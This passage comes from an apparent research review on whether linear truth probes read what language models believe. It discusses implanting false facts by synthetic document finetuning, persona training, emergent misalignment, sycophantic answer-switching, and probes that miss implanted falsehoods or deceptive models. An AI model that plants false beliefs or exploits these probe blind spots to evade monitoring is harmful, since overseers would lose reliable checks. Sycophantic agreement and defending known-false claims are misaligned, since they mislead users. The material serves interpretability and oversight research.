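Label-free probes rarely tracked Bob's answers on the quirky models, but they did track the opinion of a character, also called Alice, in the film reviews. The results differ mainly because of the training data. Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on prompts with the Alice persona, whose answers were always correct, so the probes had no separate opinion to pick up. Farquhar and colleagues trained them on reviews where the character's opinion varied at random. A direction for her opinion could then account for more variation than a direction for truth, and an unsupervised method would find the opinion direction.

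This does not explain why CCS and CRC tended to pick the correct answer rather than the one the model was about to give, since those two answers were always the same in Alice's prompts.

Adding Bob's prompts to the training set hurt the label-free probes on the quirky models too, as would be expected if the training data explain the difference. Judging by the shares of the performance gap that the two methods recovered, AUROC on Bob's hard questions fell from about 0.71 to 0.58 for CCS and to 0.65 for CRC. The probes tracked the truth less well, but they did not switch entirely to tracking Bob's answers. The new training data also contained harder questions, so Bob's prompts may not account for the whole drop.

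The wording of the prompts also affects the results. With the standard frame, which asks whether a statement is factually correct, Mallen and colleagues found no such fall for CRC on Mistral 7B. It recovered 67% of the gap when trained on all the data and 64% when trained only on Alice's easy questions. CCS still fell, from 52% to 39%. Asking about factual correctness may make truth prominent enough to be found when the persona changes, at least for CRC on this model.

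The two sets of experiments also agree more closely when the character's errors follow a rule, as Bob's do. The nearest equivalent to Bob is the anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies. In that experiment, PCA and k-means mostly tracked the correct topic, as did slightly more than half of the CCS probes. The clearest failures came from prompts that explicitly stated an opinion, where a probe could succeed by matching two words.

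Mallen and colleagues could exclude prompts containing "Bob" from the training set because they knew those prompts produced false answers. If a model's errors have no visible cue, an unlabelled training set will contain an unknown number of them. A user could train only on questions where the model is known to be truthful, but identifying those questions requires much of the information that label-free methods are meant to work without.

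## When training changes what the model represents as true

In most of the experiments so far, the model's activations contained the correct answer, and the difficulty was finding a probe that could read it. But training can change what a model represents as true. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on thousands of documents saying that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F, but the model now recommends 450°F, and a probe classifies "Cakes should be baked at 450°F" as true.

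An accurate probe detects what a model believes, so it repeats the model's errors. If the model believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, or consistently assumes 450°F when reasoning about ovens, the probe will detect that belief but won't show that it is false.

A probe could also correctly classify the claim about cakes as false even though the model represents it as true. This could happen if the probe responded to the style of the documents from which the model learned the claim.

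### How to implant a false fact

The cake example comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and measured how deeply the model believed each one. Their main method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true, including background and consequences. Another language model then writes news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world, and revises them to fit the description.

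Finetuning trains the model to predict the next token in these documents, as in pretraining, and does not have it practise answering questions about the claim. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents to make the model less likely to mention the fact in unrelated conversations. More varied synthetic documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but they greatly improved how well the belief carried over to related questions.

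The researchers compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to one of its attributes.

The false facts ranged from recent events the model could not have known about to claims that contradict basic physics. The last column below shows the results of a demanding probe test on facts implanted by SDF.

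| Kind of falsehood | Example | What the model had learned before | Result of the adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the end of the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim | Missed every fact |
| Event before the end of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports that contradict the claim | Missed 3 of 5 |
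| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Knowledge that contradicts the claim on closer inspection | Detected the facts |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts the claim | Detected the facts |

### Whether the model acts on the fact

A model could learn to repeat a claim without drawing any conclusions from it. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues gave models tasks that depended on the claim. In the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens wear out differently, so a model that believed cakes should be baked at 450°F should give a different estimate. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one,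 and the researchers left out responses that did not clearly fit either.

SDF and prompting produced beliefs that carried over to these tasks, though less reliably for egregious facts. Mechanistic editing did not, and it often changed one aspect of a fact without making the model's other answers consistent with the change.

The methods differed more when tests challenged the false claim. In one test, the model was told that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In others, it had to find the error in a text that stated the false claim, or defend its answer over four turns against a second model. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Models trained with SDF usually kept it, and some tried to convince the second model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

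Belief in the false claims was sometimes partial. The model trained on a false law of gravity used an inverse cube to solve physics problems, but labeled the same law false when asked to criticize a text. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) generally worked better for claims that were already plausible. On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answers explained about 60% of the variation between facts.

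### What the probes reported

To see whether these beliefs also appeared in the activations, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on layer 35 of each edited model. The training data came from 200 true and false answers to questions about categories, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. None of these questions concerned the implanted facts. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about the implanted fact, pairing each question once with the true answer and once with the false one.

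A test counted as a success for the false belief only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. In the cake example, these were 450°F and 350°F respectively. The criterion is strict, because a probe that called everything true would never meet it. Even so, synthetic document finetuning (SDF) reversed the probe's classifications at high rates for most facts. The main exceptions were the most egregious false facts. A user relying on the probe to recover the original fact would therefore usually have got the false one.

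Prompting produced similarly high rates, even though prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged. When the researchers told the models during probing that their training had included something false, the probe's readings changed more for prompted models than for SDF models. The probe may therefore have measured only what the model accepted under a particular prompt, rather than a belief that holds across prompts. On conversational answers, the probe often favoured the false claims even in the unedited model, so it probably did not work well on that kind of text.

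An ordinary probe may miss a direction that distinguishes implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, so the adversarial probe in the table was trained to find one. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The implanted true facts were a control, because a probe that merely detected synthetic documents would misclassify them.

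This probe detected the subtle and egregious falsehoods, but this did not mean that the model disbelieved them. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break down a similar probe's direction into features. Some features concerned false claims, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly detected how the documents presented the claim. In that case, it could correctly classify the claim as false while the model continued to reason as if it were true.

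The probe also had help that a user would lack, because when it was tested on one implanted falsehood, its training data included correct labels for the other 19. Without the control facts, it detected more of the falsehoods about events before the model's training cutoff, presumably by using traces of the synthetic documents. It still missed some of these and all the falsehoods about later events.

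Slocum and colleagues describe the facts the probe missed as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge. This is a strong description, because their search required one direction to work across all 60 subjects, and a different direction might still separate an individual fact. For events after the end of the training data, the model had never learned what really happened, so there was no correct answer to recover. The three missed facts about earlier events are better evidence that training can hide or replace a known truth, but three facts in one small model are not much to generalize from.

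### False facts supplied in the prompt

SDF normally requires new finetuning for each set of facts. In the preprint *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its system prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, then tested it on facts not used in training.

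The researchers measured belief as the share of responses that acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this share rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation in a middle layer points towards. In the original model, the lens produced words such as "false" and "wrong" for false facts. In the trained model, its results for false facts in the marked part of the prompt were much like those for true facts.

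But the trained model gave up its claims under pushback more often than models trained with SDF on a single fact, so the lack of an internal signal for falsity did not show that its belief was stable. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for following the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the measured belief rate, but they caution that training on the measure makes it harder to trust.

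### Characters with outdated beliefs

A model can also make systematic errors because it is role-playing someone who would make them. In the preprint *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

Each persona was tested on two sets of 120 statements, all false by modern standards. The first set was generated to contain claims that people of the period believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." The second contains claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a truth probe should score them similarly unless the persona affects what the probe reads.

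The lightest methods used only a prompt, either a description of the character or up to 32 questions with biographical answers. Persona finetuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. Open Character Training went further by training the model to prefer answers that fitted a short written statement of the character's outlook, then finetuning the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

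Sturgeon and colleagues compared these models with a Llama 3.3 70B model finetuned on bad medical advice. This model showed emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. It gave misaligned answers to open-ended test questions 6% of the time, compared with 0% before finetuning.

To compare probes across models, the researchers put their scores on a common scale:

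*z* = (*s* − *m*_false) / (*m*_true − *m*_false)

Here *s* is a statement's raw score, and *m*_false and *m*_true are the average scores of known false and true statements. An average falsehood has *z* = 0 and an average truth has *z* = 1. If *m*_false were −2 and *m*_true were 2, raising a statement's raw score from −1 to 0 would raise *z* from 0.25 to 0.50.

They also tested behaviour by presenting each false claim as the model's own previous answer. In one test, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, the user asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

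| Training | Probe shift | Claims defended | Reasoning consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe shifts are not directly comparable across the three kinds of training. For persona finetuning, the shift is the rise in probe score at layer 56 for the period's beliefs. For Open Character Training, it is how much more the score rose at layer 30 for those beliefs than for the matched falsehoods. For emergent misalignment, it is the rise at layer 56 for statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the behaviour rates cover 13 categories of statement.

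A closer comparison uses layer 56 throughout and subtracts the shift in a control group. By this measure, the period's beliefs rose 0.201 more than the matched falsehoods after Open Character Training, but 0.029 less after persona finetuning. In the model with emergent misalignment, the statements about atrocities rose 0.27 more than factual controls. The character training and emergent misalignment results still use different kinds of controls, but the gap between them looks much smaller than in the table.

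None of these shifts moved beliefs most of the way from false to true. After persona finetuning, the period's beliefs scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for statements that are true today and the persona would also have accepted. This kind of role-play therefore left a considerable difference for a truth probe to use. That fits the models' behaviour, since they often withdrew the false claim while staying in character.

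The amount of training does not explain the contrast with emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another Llama model on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the medical dataset. It defended 3.3% of the false claims, while a model trained on the bad medical advice defended 45.8%.

### Where probes and behaviour disagree

The model with emergent misalignment defended false claims at high rates in every category, including simple factual errors. But the probe scores for those errors rose by only 0.01. Across the 13 categories, the size of the probe shift did not significantly predict how often the models defended a claim, and it had no relation to how often they reasoned from it.

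Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the behavioural test measured a general tendency to stand by earlier statements. But the Llama model defended 56% of the falsehoods and only 35% of true statements. Training on bad advice may have taught it to defend false claims in particular, regardless of what it represented as true. A high rate of defence is therefore weak evidence that a model believes any one claim.

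The two kinds of evidence agreed better for persona finetuning. Among the period's beliefs, the model defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but positive for 14 of the 15 personas. It could arise because plausible statements score higher and are easier to defend, but a correlation of 0.15 remained when the researchers used the change in each statement's score instead of the score itself.

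One reason to be cautious about this result is that the probes learned from plain text, but the researchers applied them to statements in a chat format. In a check on Llama, the original probe still separated true from false statements in that format at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it was at chance from layer 24 to layer 30. The correlation with behaviour and the +0.124 for character training both come from layer 30.

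Deception probes may also miss harmful behaviour if the model represents it as justified. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that a probe for deceptive intent missed models trained with justifications for their conduct.

### When the truth direction moves

Finetuning can change the direction that encodes truth as well as the position of individual statements. A probe trained before finetuning may then misclassify statements in the new model, while a probe refitted afterward may measure something slightly different. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the directions of probes trained before and after finetuning. At layer 56 of Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.82 for persona finetuning, 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for Open Character Training.

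To see why this matters, let *d* be the vector from the average false statement to the average true one, and suppose the probe originally points along *d*. If finetuning rotates *d* by an angle θ without changing its length, the gap that the old probe measures falls from |*d*| to

|*d*| cos θ

With a cosine of 0.58, the gap is 58% of its former size. The old probe might still rank most statements correctly, but its threshold and scale would no longer be reliable. This is simplified, because two logistic regression probes can have different weights and still make similar predictions.

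The researchers refitted the probes for all the finetuned models, so the refitting could have produced the shifts. This was not the case for emergent misalignment, where the shift for statements denying atrocities was 0.48 with the original probe and scale, compared with 0.29 with the refitted probe. The direction of the change was the same with both probes, but its size depended heavily on the method.

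The results for Open Character Training depended more on the choice of probe. The period's beliefs rose 0.201 more than the matched falsehoods on the refitted probe, but only 0.04 more on the frozen one. When the researchers kept the original direction and recalculated the averages that define 0 and 1, the difference was 0.39. The period's beliefs therefore appeared to move towards truth on all three measures. On the refitted probe, truths unknown or unacceptable in the period also moved towards falsity, but the frozen probe's results did not confirm this.

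Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma found that prompts can have similar effects without changing the weights. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) also describe truth directions as sensitive to context. In the persona experiments, a system prompt describing the character lowered the raw scores of all the main kinds of statement at layer 30. Scores fell by 1.61 for truths that the persona would have accepted, by 1.88 for the matched falsehoods, and by only 0.91 for the period's beliefs. A fixed threshold could misclassify some true statements just because the prompt mentioned Darwin.

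In these figures, the period's beliefs also gained only relative to other statements. Unrelated material can produce some of this effect. On Llama, general facts from Wikipedia created a difference of about 0.35 between the period's beliefs and the matched falsehoods, compared with 0.88 for 32 biographical questions and answers. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the general facts did not favour the period's beliefs.

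The persona prompts had much less effect than the prompts Slocum and colleagues used to implant facts, which often reversed the probe's answers. One likely reason is that the fact-implanting prompts asserted the false claim in detail, while a persona prompt described a character and left the model to infer what the character believed. The models and probes were similar but the statements were different, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

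A prompt may also change what a model believes. Sturgeon and colleagues cite an argument by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) that this makes deception hard to identify, because a model that contradicts itself in two conversations may have different beliefs in each. Similarly, if a truth probe scores the same sentence differently under two prompts, the model's belief may have changed, or the probe may have stopped measuring it properly.

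### Truth or plausibility

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe might respond to how plausible a statement sounds or how likely it is to appear in a text. They trained their probes on simple facts and errors, but the period's beliefs are plausible-sounding theories that many people once accepted. A persona could make a statement of such a theory more likely, and so raise its probe score, without making the model believe it.

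The researchers also tested whether the truth probe was detecting what the persona would endorse. A separate endorsement probe could distinguish the period's beliefs from the matched falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). Before a persona was introduced, the truth probe also gave the beliefs and the falsehoods similar scores. In the Llama models with Open Character Training, 61% of the difference between the two groups remained after the researchers removed the endorsement direction from the activations.

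This is good evidence that the probe was not just identifying the persona's opinions. It is weaker evidence that the probe was not tracking plausibility, because a sentence that is no more likely than another in ordinary text can become more likely when Darwin is speaking. The check on endorsement could not detect that change because it used the original model without a persona.

Synthetic documents raise the same problem, since training on 40,000 texts about baking at 450°F makes the claim familiar as well as credible. The implanted facts that the adversarial probe failed to detect were also among the most plausible before training. But familiarity alone would not explain why a model used 450°F in code for an oven or took it into account when estimating a bakery's costs. For implanted facts, the model's behavior in such tasks is stronger evidence of belief than the probe's score.

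## Errors that nobody trained in on purpose

In the quirky models and the secret-bit game, researchers knew the correct answer was available to the model because they had either trained the model to give it or stated it in the prompt. Ordinary language models also make systematic errors, such as repeating common misconceptions, agreeing with mistaken users, favouring one answer option over another, and naming the same wrong author whenever someone asks who wrote a certain book.

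When a model makes an error that nobody trained in on purpose, a researcher can usually look up the correct answer but has no independent evidence that the model ever learned it. If a probe repeats the error, the probe may have failed, or the model may never have learned the correct answer. If the probe gives the correct answer, that result is also the main evidence that the model knew it.

Some researchers avoid this problem by using only facts that a model gets right under neutral conditions. For its examples of sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) keeps a pair of statements only if a model answers yes to the true one and no to the false one. Otherwise the model might agree with the user only because it didn't know the claim was false. But this filter also removes any misconception that the model repeats under every prompt,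 and a probe would be most useful for those errors.

### Correct answers behind wrong ones

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained correctness probes, which read a model's activations for an answer it has written and predict whether the answer is right. They tested four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets and let the models answer in their own words. The probes worked best when they read the activations at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the probabilities of the answer's words and 0.74 for P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true.

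A correctness probe can score well without information about the correct answer, because it may only be detecting that a question is hard for the model. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. Orgad and colleagues also compared different answers to the same question, so question difficulty could not help the probe. In some cases the probe picked the correct answer from the activations even though the model usually generated a wrong one. The probes did not transfer well between tasks that need different skills.

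*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a definition of hidden knowledge. It pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible incorrect one, and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs, so a method that ranks five of them correctly gets 0.83. A model has hidden knowledge if some method that reads its activations does clearly better on this measure than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

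"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model's answers were sampled 1,000 times per question, and another language model graded them as correct or incorrect. In all three models, a linear probe trained on separate questions was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than three scores based on output probabilities. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

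In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer in 9% of the questions, although the model had never produced it. This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary model can have the right answer even when it persistently gives wrong ones. The probe is less useful for correcting these errors because it only ranks answers it is given. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms. A further 40% gain was not possible because the model never generated the correct answers.

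### Probes against output probabilities

Before a model chooses a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token and converts the logits into probabilities. Anyone with access to the logits can read them without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026, preprint) examines how much a probe adds to them.

The main task uses 30 patterns of logical argument, each filled in with 20 topics. The model sees the premises and a candidate conclusion, and must answer YES if the conclusion follows and NO if it doesn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid. The others differ from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually a reversal from positive to negative or vice versa.

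Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 of the 30 patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each pattern. The probe's AUROC was 0.964. The margin, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, so the model's output already contained about 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing. The probe's AUROC alone would therefore suggest that far more information was missing from the output than actually was.

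The margin ranked the conclusions well, but it was positive for all of them. Its average lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the threshold between NO and YES. A small example shows the effect of such a shift:

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 4 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6 | YES | 2 | YES |
| B | Yes | 5 | YES | 1 | YES |
| C | No | 3 | YES | −1 | NO |
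| D | No | 2 | YES | −2 | NO |

The original answers are right in two of the four cases, although every valid conclusion has a higher margin than every invalid one. Subtracting 4 from each margin corrects both mistakes without changing the order.

Villuri and colleagues fitted one such constant on 29 patterns at a time and applied it to the remaining one, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labels, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, also mostly by shifting the margins. They moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of the threshold and left the ranking largely unchanged.

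The probe's score is also somewhat inflated, because a negated conclusion can sound odd even to a reader who hasn't seen the premises. Without the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. On false conclusions that used the same words but swapped the roles of two things, it scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model must have used the premises there, but much of the overall score came from the conclusions alone.

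Larger models of the same family had less of a problem with the threshold:

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this problem. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01. On the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly, the probe was right 63.4% of the time.

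### Errors that a new threshold cannot repair

Villuri and colleagues also varied the prompt on five models, using three wordings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a relevant meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy depended mainly on how far the margins had shifted from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93).

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, for example "B" if the conclusion follows and "A" if it doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. Suppose the valid conclusions in the example above had margins of 2 and 3 and the invalid ones 5 and 6. Subtracting 4 would make all four answers wrong, and no other constant would get more than two right. Subtracting 4 and changing the sign of every result would make all four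 right, but a user would first have to know that the ranking was reversed. A user of a label-free probe would also have to find out whether its ranking was reversed.

A threshold cannot add information that the output lacks either. In a second task, an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a claim about its final position. The false positions are the correct endpoints of other paths, so the claim alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was very little to recover. On shorter paths, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Most of the probe's improvement over guessing was missing from the output, so the finding from the logic task does not hold in general.

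Training on human preferences did not create the bias towards YES. The base version of the 0.6B model, which had no such training, already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold. The evidence covers only artificial tasks in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

A shifted threshold also can't account for the gap Gekhman and colleagues measured, because they compared rankings of answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change a ranking. Villuri and colleagues raise a different doubt. When they asked models to write the conclusion themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did (AUROC 0.947 versus 0.818 for the 4B model under strict marking). Their small models often failed by writing fragments, so this doubt may matter less when the answers are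 all names.

### Correctness or the model's own judgement

Even a probe that predicts correctness better than the output probabilities do may detect the model's judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, so correct labels don't show which one the probe detects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests probes on cases where the two disagree.

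Lu sampled eight answers to each maths problem and question about film actors, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Where a question had both right and wrong answers, Lu took one right and one wrong answer and asked the same model whether it believed each was correct. Lu counted only judgements with a probability of at least 70%. The probes read the activations at the end of the answer, before Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer.

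A probe for correctness should score correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed, while a probe for self-judgement should do the opposite. Lu trained difference-in-means probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874, equivalent to AUROCs for correctness of 0.126 to 0.433.

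The explanation is similar to the one for negated statements. A difference-in-means probe trained only on answers where correctness and self-judgement agree learns the sum of the correctness and self-judgement directions. If self-judgement changes the activations more than correctness does, the probe's output matches the model's judgement when the two conflict.

Lu then estimated the two directions separately, giving all four combinations of correctness and endorsement equal weight. The self-judgement direction transferred between maths and films in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored below chance (0.5) every time, from 0.167 to 0.441. In all 16 tests on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the self-judgement direction again scored above 0.5 and the correctness direction scored below 0.5.

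These results make sense if the probes measure something close to belief. A model presumably believes many of the wrong answers it endorses, and an accurate probe of belief should give those answers high scores. Endorsement could also reflect how familiar or fluent an answer is. Either way, a probe trained on correct labels to catch a model's misconceptions may give those misconceptions high scores. The test provides little evidence about how often this would happen, because Lu selected confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes got right. Lu also tested only linear directions based on averages, so a different kind of probe might do better.

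### Agreement with a mistaken user

When a model gives in to a mistaken user, it has sometimes given the right answer a moment earlier, which is direct evidence that it could produce it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B the TruthfulQA questions and then expressed polite doubt about each answer. The model switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 21% of cases and from incorrect to correct in 11%. It stayed correct in 31% and incorrect in 36%.

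A linear probe on the residual stream identified harmful switches from correct to incorrect answers with up to 99.6% accuracy. Some of this accuracy may come from the wording of the replies, since a model that gives in often apologizes first. The direction for giving in overlapped little with truth directions from earlier work. When a model switches this way, the user can still find the correct answer earlier in the conversation. Answers that stayed incorrect are the harder problem, and Genadi and colleagues left them out of their study.

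*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* applies truth probes to a similar situation. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to science and maths questions from MMLU. They then asked the questions again, adding an invented biography of the user, such as one with a doctorate in mathematics, and the answer this user believed. They counted an answer as a sycophantic lie if the model changed it to match the user's. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these lies in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including the lies, did well, so the information could be recovered with labelled examples of sycophantic lies.

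Assistant training seems to have made the probes transfer less well. Probes trained on other kinds of truth reached 0.74 in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

A changed answer need not be a lie, however. If a mathematician tells the model that the answer is A, the model may have good reason to update towards A, and a truth probe should then score A as true. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a way to distinguish updating from sycophancy by attributing the same false claim to either the user or another source, and by varying who the prompt says will see the model's answer. If other sources sway the model as much as the user does, at least part of the effect is ordinary updating on the prompt. If the model agrees with the claim less often when the user can't see the answer, its agreement was probably sycophantic.

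Another approach is to use a probe to infer what the model knows. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) trains a truth probe on neutral prompts and uses it to select cases in which the model seems to know that the user is wrong but agrees anyway. This works only if the probe stays accurate when the user pressures the model.

In a single-author preprint, *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a case where a probe did not recover what the model knew. Tran trained a correctness probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to TriviaQA questions and then froze it. The probe's AUROC was 0.848 on the first answers but fell to 0.649 after the user objected and proposed a wrong answer. The AUROC of P(True), which needs only the model's output, went from 0.852 to 0.862. The probe's score tended to rise when the model kept a wrong answer, as if it measured how settled the answer was. Llama-3-8B showed a similar rise, but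 four other models showed no clear rise on questions the probe had not seen in training.

### Errors that survive asking again

A common way to check an answer without a probe is to ask the question several times, sometimes reworded, and see whether the answers agree. This catches random slips. If a model slips independently in 20% of its attempts, three attempts will all be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But if it misreads the question the same way every time, all three attempts will give the same wrong answer, so agreement alone can't distinguish a systematic error from a correct answer.

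Tran collected 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly twice. Asking three more times corrected two of the answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When the model could abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly twice, so abstaining was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. This doesn't show that the model already knew the answer, because it mostly adopted whatever answer the user gave it. In a separate test on 200 questions, stating the correct answer fixed 57 wrong answers, while stating a plausible wrong answer led the model to abandon 77 right ones.

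Checking the model's written reasoning runs into the same difficulty. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, another single-author preprint, Hegde (2026) had LLaMA-2-7B-chat solve 1,319 school maths problems and tested whether each solution was internally consistent. In 67.1% of the wrong solutions, every equation was true. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for muffins, and she sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get $82, all with correct arithmetic.

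A detector trained on such signs of inconsistency reached an AUROC of 0.741. It was less likely to flag solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly (12%) than correct solutions (18.3%).

Hegde had more success by changing the question. The method alters one number, works out what the model's written steps would now give, and compares this with the model's answer to the altered question. When the eggs cost $5, the original steps give $205, but the model answered $450, so the method rejects the solution as unreliable. On 847 questions, this test rejected 81.4% of the solutions based on a wrong plan or a misread question, but also 45.5% of the correct ones. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% overall.

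About 39% of the passing solutions are still wrong. A model that applies the same mistaken plan to the new numbers will pass, because the test compares the model with itself. LLaMA-2-7B-chat is weak by current standards, and a stronger model would make fewer of these mistakes, but the test would still miss any mistake the model made consistently.

Repeated sampling can identify which errors are stable. Orgad and colleagues sorted errors by whether a model gave the same wrong answer each time or many different ones, and found that separate probes could predict the type from the activations. These predictions could help a user decide whether to ask again, but they don't provide the correct answer.

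### Training labels with the same misconception

So far, the people training the probes have had correct labels. Suppose instead that the labellers believe a common misconception, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. If the model also represents the claim as true, the probe learns the error.

If a claim is labelled true but the model represents it as false, the label and the activations conflict. A few such labels may not matter, because a linear probe also has to fit all the other statements and may disagree with the wrong labels. But if the activations also contain a direction for what people generally believe, that direction fits the labels better than truth does. The human simulator has the same advantage over the direct translator when people make mistakes in the SmartVault's training data.

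Testing the probe on more labels from the same people compounds the problem, because the test penalizes the probe for being right where they are wrong. If they mislabel 50 of 1,000 test statements, a probe that classifies every statement correctly scores 95%, while one that matches their beliefs scores 100%. A researcher who chooses a layer or a training method by its test score would then select the second probe.

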